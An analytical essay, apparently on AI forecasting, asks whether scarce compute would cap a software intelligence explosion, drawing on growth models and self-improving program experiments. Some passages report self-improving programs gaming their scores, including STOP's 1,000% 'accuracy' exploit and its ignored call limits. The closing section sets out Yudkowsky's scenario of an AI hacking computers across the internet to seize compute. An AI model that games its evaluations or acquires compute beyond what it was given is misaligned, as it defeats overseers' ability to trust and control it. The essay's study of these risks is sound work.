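Labour's share is the percentage by which F rises when labour rises by 1%. It is a half today. With s = 0.83, it equals 1/[1 + (L/K)^0.2], so it falls as labour outgrows compute. (Since λ allows for duplicated work, it also lowers the cap on speed. With λ = 0.6, the maximum is 8 times today's speed instead of 32.)

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, ideas get harder to find only slowly. The exponent starts at 1.1, so growth is initially super-exponential. By the time AI labour has grown 32-fold, labour's share has dropped to a third and n to 1, and each doubling after that takes longer than the last. When n reaches 1, F has risen only to 4.2, far below its maximum of 32, so scarce compute can end the acceleration long before research gets near its top speed.

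Extra compute can temporarily release a loop that scarce compute is holding back. At 50 times today's labour, n is 0.99 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the developer then doubles its experiment compute, n rises to 1.01 and doublings get shorter again, as the threshold view predicts. They keep getting shorter until labour reaches 64 times its present level. With ten times the experiment compute, that limit would be 320 times. Each addition leads to another period of acceleration, which ends when labour outgrows compute again.

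The effect of new chips also depends on how they are used. The exponent n depends on the ratio of labour to experiment compute, so a developer that doubled both the chips running AI researchers and the chips running experiments would not change n. Research would go faster, but each doubling would still take longer than the last.

In the long run, n approaches 1 − β if s is below 1 and 1 + λ − β if s is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive equivalent conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. With s below 1 and compute fixed, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, so s is the most important quantity to measure.

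### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate s for AI research. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates.

Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips that will do a given amount of research. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per researcher. The strength of this response gives s:

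log(compute per researcher) = s × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and companies used far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of s is 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not cap progress.

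The second specification counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. If frontier models take 100 times as much compute to train as they used to, an experiment at 1% of that size also takes 100 times as much. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose, and rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if researchers could do little without these experiments. The estimate of s falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier-size experiments.

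The same spending record therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. But the baseline rests on better data.

The weakest figure is research compute, which the companies don't publish by year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't harm the baseline as long as it is constant. But in the second specification, a constant ratio fixes the number of frontier-size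 experiments at the same value throughout, although the method relies on measuring how that number responds to prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second specification's estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks. It drops to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value below 1 makes compute and labour complements. With equal weights, 0.89 would cap research at about 325 times its present speed, whereas 2.58 implies no cap. Twenty-seven observations are too few to settle whether the value is above or below 1, and therefore whether there is a cap. They also describe human researchers in a period when the balance between labour and compute changed far less than it would if AI multiplied the workforce thousands of times.

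By September 2026, the evidence had not improved much. Chan and colleagues call it "mixed". They read the limited data as implying that a software explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do need it. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and better extrapolation methods might be among the first things automated researchers look for.

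### Could thought replace experiments?

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories are a good guide to AI research. Most measure changes within about a year. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful, and s appears to be closer to 1. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The ratio of labour to capital also usually varies only about twofold in the factory data, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate of s, but they aren't enough to establish a higher one.

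He also objects that the factory data include the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is roughly right, better researchers can get much more from the same compute. But the survey collected only eight guesses, all about human talent, so it is weak evidence of how large this effect could be.

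Davidson bases his estimate mainly on what he finds plausible. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He finds it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would do so less than 30-fold. He therefore thinks s is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up, and no observation so far rules that out.

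A little direct evidence suggests that thinking can save compute. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, researchers stopped the model Claude Opus 5 from sitting idle while an experiment ran. It had to keep working until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions of its results and conditions for abandoning an experiment, much as Davidson imagined. Its total cost rose by 53%, and it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, however, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

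Some current agents are too poor at designing experiments to benefit from better hardware. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. When OpenAI's Codex was given much more powerful chips for eight of these projects, its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Compute could still become the limit once agents design experiments well enough to use it.

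### Are experiments really in fixed supply?

The capped formula holds K constant, but Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments would then grow in proportion to A, as AI labour does, so the ratio of experiments to labour would stay constant and the cap would disappear for any value of s.

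Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those at near-frontier scale. A developer can run only 100 experiments that each use 1% of its compute, however efficient its software becomes. Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips in that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. He sees no sign that progress slowed.

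Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that "small" experiments have themselves grown. An experiment on a few hundred of the best chips is small compared with a frontier training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had for such work a few years earlier. Progress may have continued because of this growth, even as experiments shrank relative to the largest models. If so, the past ten years are weak evidence about a loop whose experiments could not grow.

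Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes. Developers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, build better scaffolds or have models generate their own training data, and a loop needs only one route that doesn't run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues show why the number of routes could matter less than he suggests. Besides experiment compute, a loop could run short of high-quality data, compute for training, or compute to run the AI researchers.

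He concludes that scarce compute probably wouldn't block a software explosion in its early stages, but could well do so later. Within his preferred range for s, he thinks the exact value makes little difference until AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. His formula supports this only loosely, because with a thousand times as much labour, research goes 32 times as fast if s is 1 and 10 times as fast if s is 0.83, already a threefold difference.

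Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks, though he calls these numbers "very tentative". He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds an explosion in 49% of simulations. This doesn't contradict Davidson's estimate, because the paper uses a less demanding definition and a model that deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute. Including them would probably lower the percentage.

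### Improvements that need scale

Compute could also matter because some ideas work only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the components had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, made this small model only about eight times as efficient.

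They then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language models before the transformer. They trained both at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. Each design's prediction error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, fell as a power of the compute used:

LSTM error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

transformer error ∝ compute^(−0.093)

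Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage widens with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The two exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A laboratory with 100 times as much compute as another therefore gets an efficiency gain about six times as large from the same invention.

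Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gain from moving from LSTMs to early transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a further 3.7-fold gain, and smaller changes added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together and allowing for rounding, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. For training runs of only 10^16 calculations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

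The exact figures are sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by 25% either way, holding the error measured at 10^16 calculations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute and points to better training data as another explanation for fast progress. Better data explains more easily than scale does why models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

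Josephson and his colleagues had reached a similar view by sorting past advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale. Three of them (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together made a 165-million-parameter model about 3.5 times as efficient. Compute-dependent advances help small models little, or even make them worse, but can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large ones. Josephson's main example is the transformer, and another is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its benefits were not obvious when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019, because these rarely ran short of memory, but several large models later used it.

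By his rough estimate, compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the historical gain. This figure is less reliable than Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, because his team ran its tests at a single scale and relied on the literature to classify many advances. He also left out improvements made after the main training run, which have since become a large part of progress.

Good algorithms can evidently replace a lot of hardware. Josephson's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But he judges that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so a much smaller developer would have gained less from them.

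These findings weaken Davidson's argument that algorithmic progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Some of that progress may have come from old inventions becoming more useful as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, because the design never changes. A loop running on fixed compute wouldn't get this apparent progress.

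### What a loop on fixed compute would miss

Fixed compute can both hide an improvement and reduce its value. If AI researchers had invented the transformer with a small stock of chips that never grew, its advantage over a carefully tuned LSTM would have been modest, and they might have abandoned it. Even if they had kept it, they would have gained only a fraction of the benefit it provides at scale.

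Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* groups undiscovered algorithms into pools that become accessible once training runs reach a certain size. Researchers gradually exhaust each pool as they find its best ideas. More compute makes new pools accessible and the algorithms in them easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so noticing its advantage would take less skill than at a smaller scale.

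Extra compute can therefore change the form of growth. A larger gain from an invention already in use raises capability only once, but a new pool of ideas makes good ones easier to find, which lowers β and can raise n above 1. A developer that had been improving its software on fixed compute would see progress slow down, then speed up after it expanded its data centres. The acceleration could continue after the expansion ended, until the new pool ran low too.

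The same picture can also support the opposite conclusion about a software explosion, as Forethought's notes explain. If past progress depended on growing compute, a loop without such growth should go more slowly than past trends suggest. But if different scales offer different ideas, past trends are a poor guide to what remains to be found. A developer that stopped expanding at training runs of 10^32 calculations might have many algorithms to find that were unavailable at 10^27, and its loop could take off on fixed compute. The outcome would then depend largely on how much compute the developer had when it stopped expanding, and nobody can estimate how many algorithms remain to be found at a new scale from the number found at earlier ones.

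It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond predicting text. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. A model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so the method probably works only above a certain scale, and Forethought leans towards that view in its notes. But no one has measured how the benefits of reinforcement learning change with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

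### Losses that grow with resources

Adding resources could also weaken a loop. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building better AI, but expects wasted and repeated work to increase as developers add compute and agents. He predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

Lambert's main reason is that agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's prediction error. But a better score doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when a gain on one task must not damage others. He also borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the better scientists understand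 intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century, which is weak support because a patent count ignores how important each patent is. Lambert's remarks on training are more persuasive, but they describe how the work is done now, and he doesn't measure how losses grow with the number of agents.

If he is right, λ falls as the workforce grows. Suppose a large expansion lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4, so another doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by only 32%. With β = 0.5, n falls from 1.1 to 0.9. The extra resources would then turn an acceleration into a slowdown, the opposite of the threshold view's prediction.

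In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) goes further and argues that only so much research can usefully happen in parallel at any given time. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, so automation could raise the limit in one large jump, and better ways of organising agents could raise it further.

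Whether growth accelerates then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology, Trammell expects an explosion that takes longer to develop. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. More chips can supply more researchers at once, but finding ways for them to work together is itself a research problem subject to the same limit.

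## What have self-improving programs done with better models and more compute?

Researchers have to guess the exponents in growth models, but they can run a program that revises itself and observe where it stops improving, as they have done since the 1980s. Most of these programs have a fixed outer procedure and eventually reach a plateau. Extra compute may only raise the plateau to a higher level of capability, or it may remove the plateau, as the threshold view requires.

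### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO in the 1980s. It worked by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could apply them to one another. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It could even revise the rules it used to revise rules. Lenat said most of the conceptual work went into finding a way to write rules that could change themselves without breaking.

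EURISKO designed a fleet that won the championship of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, although it had never played a human. Lenat also used it to design computer circuits. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements. Lenat pruned its heuristics himself, and eventually he couldn't get it to improve any further.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on AI systems that invent their own concepts, explains that EURISKO could revise its standards for what was worth pursuing, and that some of its heuristics gamed the criterion used to score them. The paper also warns that AM, Lenat's earlier program for discovering mathematics, seemed inventive largely because it made random changes to small programs in a notation where such changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

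In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky blamed EURISKO's failure on a lack of insight. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, whereas people can use abstract knowledge to skip most of a search. Lenat had a different theory, which led him to spend years on Cyc, a project to give computers a huge store of everyday knowledge. On either account, faster hardware would have produced more attempts without supplying the missing insight or knowledge. But a blind search gets further with more attempts, so someone who believes in thresholds can answer that EURISKO had too few.

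One example from the same debate is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster and can be run on itself. Suppose it always runs out of time before it has found every possible speed-up, and the first pass makes it 20% faster. On the second pass it gets 20% more work done, which leaves it 24% faster than the original. The third pass brings it to 24.8%, and later passes never take it beyond 25%.

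The next table extends the example to faster hardware. It shows the compiler's final speed, relative to the original compiler on the same machine, under two assumptions about how the speed-up depends on how much the compiler searches.

| Hardware speed | Final speed if the speed-up is proportional to the search | Final speed if each doubling of the search adds 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
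| 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 5 | no limit | 1.49 |
| 100 | no limit | 1.96 |

Hardware five times as fast removes the plateau if good changes stay equally easy to find throughout the search, but even hardware 100 times as fast only raises it if they get scarcer. EURISKO's slowdown suggests that good changes were getting scarcer, although we can't infer from one stalled program what it would have done with a thousand times the compute.

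### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a fixed outer procedure that works much better. For each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using the search and trains the network on the results. The network then plays better without the search, which makes the next search stronger. The program starts from random play and needs no human games.

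Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how compute affects this loop. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length, and had 2,800 snapshots saved during training play one another.

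Every training run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play up to a plateau. The best rating achievable with a given amount of compute rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Performance never jumped suddenly. Jones had wondered whether it would, and a jump might have meant that a network had discovered a key idea.

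He compares the result to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In that game too, a player with twice its opponent's compute has a two-thirds chance of winning. If Hex works the same way, extra compute gives a player more draws from the same pool of strategies. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

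Jones's figures give a rough estimate of the growth exponent n. A gain of 500 Elo from ten times the compute multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18, so the odds grow as compute to the power 1.25. If a developer used compute at a constant rate and always trained the best network its compute allowed, n would be 0.2, and each doubling of the odds would take about 1.7 times as long as the last. Supplying compute ten times as fast would raise only the coefficient b. This is far from super-exponential growth, even though a better player does help to train the next one.

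Networks also needed a minimum amount of compute to play better than at random, and that minimum rose fourfold with each step in board size. Above it, however, progress was smooth.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models let a program revise its own code with some understanding of what the code does. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, using each new version for the next round while the language model stayed the same. They scored each improver by how well the programs it produced solved a test problem.

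In the main test problem, a hidden rule labeled strings of ten binary digits according to whether certain digits added up to an odd or an even number, and some of the labels were wrong. The program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh examples rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a set of logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

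The same loop made performance worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at revising the improver, even though it started with a slightly higher score (65% against 61%). Some of its changes, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to a short test program but ruined the longer improver. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that emergent abilities may explain part of the difference between the models.

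The researchers also thought that a larger budget and better scaffolds might help weaker models, but they didn't test this. Extra attempts would help only if the scores were reliable, and sometimes they weren't. One program exploited a mistake in the scoring to achieve an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the language model, programs that ignored the limits did better, so the loop selected them. Some apparent self-improvement can therefore be a program learning to use more compute.

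### Can a model tell when it is right?

A self-improving program needs a way to tell which of its outputs are good. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models do this without outside help. A model wrote 128 answers to each question, judged them itself, and kept the ones it considered best. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. Training the model on the answers it kept can raise its accuracy by about the size of this gap, so a model with a gap of zero would not improve.

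On mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with almost any method of judging, but larger models did. When Song and colleagues divided the gap by the room left for improvement, the result grew steadily with the compute used to train the model, at least under some methods. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to this divided gap. The undivided gap showed no such trend.

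The need for a minimum size was clearest in sudoku. The researchers gave 288 small puzzles to four models from the Qwen-2 family. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer and gained nothing from checking their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and about 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking still requires sufficient reasoning ability. On trivia questions, even the largest model gained almost nothing, because checking an answer requires the same facts as giving it.

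The minimum also depends on how a model judges its answers. In a comparison of methods on the Qwen-2 family, the smallest model had a larger gap than the largest model (3.4 points versus 2.4) when each estimated the probability that an answer was correct. When the smallest model reasoned about each answer first, its gap was less than one point.

Song and colleagues then repeated the process in rounds, each time training models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own chosen answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models stopped improving about as quickly as smaller ones. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected unusual answers that were correct. Another experiment suggests that the gap also fell because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. When the researchers gave the same judge a stronger model's answers,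 the gap shrank.

A self-improvement loop gains something if its first round brings an improvement, but, like Fermi's pile, it sustains itself only if each round brings at least as much improvement as the one before. A larger first gain raises the total but doesn't keep the loop going. Training compute made these models good enough to produce a first improvement, but there is no sign that it brought them any closer to sustaining the loop.

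Later work has mostly confirmed that such loops level off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a mathematical argument by Zenil that a language model can't improve without limit by training on its own output unless it has a continuing supply of outside information or a way to build symbolic models of the world. The survey concludes that open-ended improvement requires new data, compute or contact with an environment, or a kind of design that current systems lack.

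Extra compute helped AlphaZero for so long because the rules determined the correct result of every game, however strong the players had become. A language model that marks its own answers has no such check, so more compute only lets it repeat its misjudgements more often. It would gain more if the compute were used to run experiments or tests whose results it could not have guessed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

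Software offers such tests, because a program either runs correctly or fails. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used them to build a coding agent that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial, which is impossible in practice. The Darwin version tries a change and measures the result. Each round has five steps:

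1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds this feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

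After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from the initial 20% to 50% on the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agent had given itself more precise editing tools and a way to attempt a task several times, with a language model choosing the best attempt. Making several attempts uses more compute per task, so not all of the gain came from using compute better.

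The language models stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. To see whether the recursion mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. So an agent that is better at programming also seems to be better at improving agents. Recursive self-improvement needs this feedback, but the comparison does not show that it was strong enough to sustain itself.

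The full system was still improving after the middle rounds of the experiment. An agent created in round 56 scored worse than its parent but had a descendant that beat every earlier agent. The researchers call it an open question whether a longer run would have kept improving. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and they report runs of only that length. Because the system keeps every working agent, it can in principle reach any path to improvement with enough compute, but that doesn't determine how long the next improvement would take to find.

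The experiment does show how much a better model can matter. The researchers tested the original agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run with other language models.

| Language model | Original agent | Self-improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Switching from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 did not raise the original agent's score but raised the improved agent's by almost ten points. Better models and better scaffolds seem to make each other more valuable. If a loop could improve both, each gain might lead to larger ones, but the Darwin Gödel Machine could improve only its scaffold. Its creators left retraining the model for future work, partly because of the compute it would require.

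### Its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their scores, but an agent that codes well may produce weak descendants. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system with an exact measure of this productivity could imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from a limited number of tests, which use compute.

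*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes how agents decide what to modify. Earlier agents usually looked at one failure on one task, while this one compares results across tasks and family lines. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite the instructions that produce new agents, including the part that does the rewriting. The agent can now change much of the outer procedure that used to be fixed, though the system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. This doesn't guarantee faster growth, since EURISKO could also revise its own methods of revision.

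Test scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for one successor and 78.3% for another on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. But the systems used different language models, so the increase can't be credited to better self-improvement loops alone.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop closer to the kind that matters for an intelligence explosion, because the agent's job is AI research. The system, AIDE², rewrites its own code, tests each new version on research tasks, and keeps the changes that do best on evaluations hidden from it. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and better memory management. The best version matched or beat a strong research agent built by human engineers, and the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Progress would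 be accelerating if later improvements came sooner or were larger, but the total of seven doesn't show whether either happened.

The most useful experiment would run one such loop several times with the same language model and very different amounts of compute. Jones did this for board games, but comparable tests of self-improving agents are hard to find. Genewein and colleagues list how to measure the scaling of each form of recursive improvement as one of the field's open problems.

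The closest evidence suggests a plateau. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) notes that giving a finished model more compute to work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and that raising the performance ceiling has required further training. It also cites a coding agent that ran for 17 hours on a fixed scaffold and used a billion tokens but still hit a ceiling. That was a single run, so it can't show how the ceiling depends on compute.

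### A threshold of self-knowledge?

These loops may level off because the programs don't understand themselves well enough. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that an AI system can keep improving itself only once it reaches an "introspection threshold", the point at which it can simulate its own workings and predict what a change would do.

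The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. Von Neumann thought there was a "critical size" of complexity. Below it, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, and above it the process "can become explosive". His self-copying machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The builder makes the new machine's parts from the blueprint, and the copier copies the blueprint for the new machine.

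The paper's mathematics starts from a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. If the procedure simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and rewrites the program accordingly, the theorem guarantees that some program does all this to itself.

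Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a self-improving program can reach any possible source code through a finite series of rewrites. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program with full control over its own rewriting must contain a description of itself, and that no general method can decide whether a given rewrite is an improvement.

The paper conjectures that sustained self-improvement requires this kind of self-description, but adds that meeting the requirement would not guarantee steadily better performance. It reports no new data, offers no way to measure how close a system is to the threshold, and leaves open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. Its review of other researchers' experiments finds that current language models have only partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

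The theorems fall far short of proving the conjecture. A program that can reach any source code need not improve, and one construction in the proofs works through every possible text in order. The formal requirement is also easy to meet, since a line of Python can print its own source code. Improvement seems to depend on whether a program can distinguish good changes from bad ones, which AlphaZero could do without any description of itself. AlphaZero doesn't refute the conjecture, because it never rewrites its own procedure, but it shows that long-lasting improvement is possible without introspection.

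Even if the conjecture is correct, it gives little reason to think that compute alone could get a program past the threshold. More compute would let a program simulate itself for longer, but it would not let a language model read and change its own weights. That inability is one of the main obstacles, according to the paper. Von Neumann's critical size likewise refers to a machine's complexity, so if a machine below that size ran faster, it would only produce its simpler descendants sooner.

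## What changes if the loop adds to its own compute?

The self-improving programs described so far all ran on hardware that people had given them. A more capable system might get hold of more. It could take over existing chips, which would give it a one-time increase. Or it could keep earning money for new chips and helping to design and make them, which would make compute part of the feedback loop.

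### Taking over existing chips

A hardware overhang is existing hardware that a new AI system could quickly start using. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It studies the code of operating systems and routers instead, finds weaknesses, and takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky also described a legal route, in which the AI might rent a vast amount of computing power and pay for it by using half to run a service in almost unlimited demand.

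He didn't think more compute would rescue a bad design, and wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. For a better but still imperfect system, he guessed that 10,000 times the compute might make self-improvement ten times as fast, which corresponds to λ = 0.25 in the growth equation. The fifty years of work would take five, and only the coefficient b would change.

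Yudkowsky also expected each later improvement to be worth more because it would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, just as a 1% innovation is worth more to a larger company. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 processor-years to find and makes everything run 1% faster. On 1,000 processors, it saves the work of ten, so it takes a century to save as much work as it took to find. On ten million processors, that takes under four days, so a stalled loop could start again.

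Whether the loop would stall again depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each one makes finding the next 2% harder, the payback time slowly lengthens until it is back to a century after about 935 improvements. By then the extra hardware has helped make the software some 11,000 times as efficient as at the start, but the loop still stalls for the same reason as before.

Bostrom also thought hardware could make a takeoff fast. *Superintelligence 6* summarises his view that hardware may have low "recalcitrance", his term for resistance to improvement, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In the longer run, he expected chips to keep improving, and thought a surge in demand from AI might raise prices and so encourage manufacturers to expand. At first, though, the same budget would buy fewer chips at those higher prices.

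A commenter in the reading group replied that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that a weaker system couldn't, but that this matters mostly for a small project, such as one run by nine people in a basement. A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have most of what money can buy.

### Early and late takeoffs

The size of the overhang may depend on when the AI arrives. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argued that an early takeoff would be slower and more predictable than a late one. If hardware limits AI, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford a computer that can run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the takeoff can go only as fast as the hardware supply grows. If software limits AI, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing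 ideas, so once researchers find them, they can run many copies at once, or one very fast or very large system.

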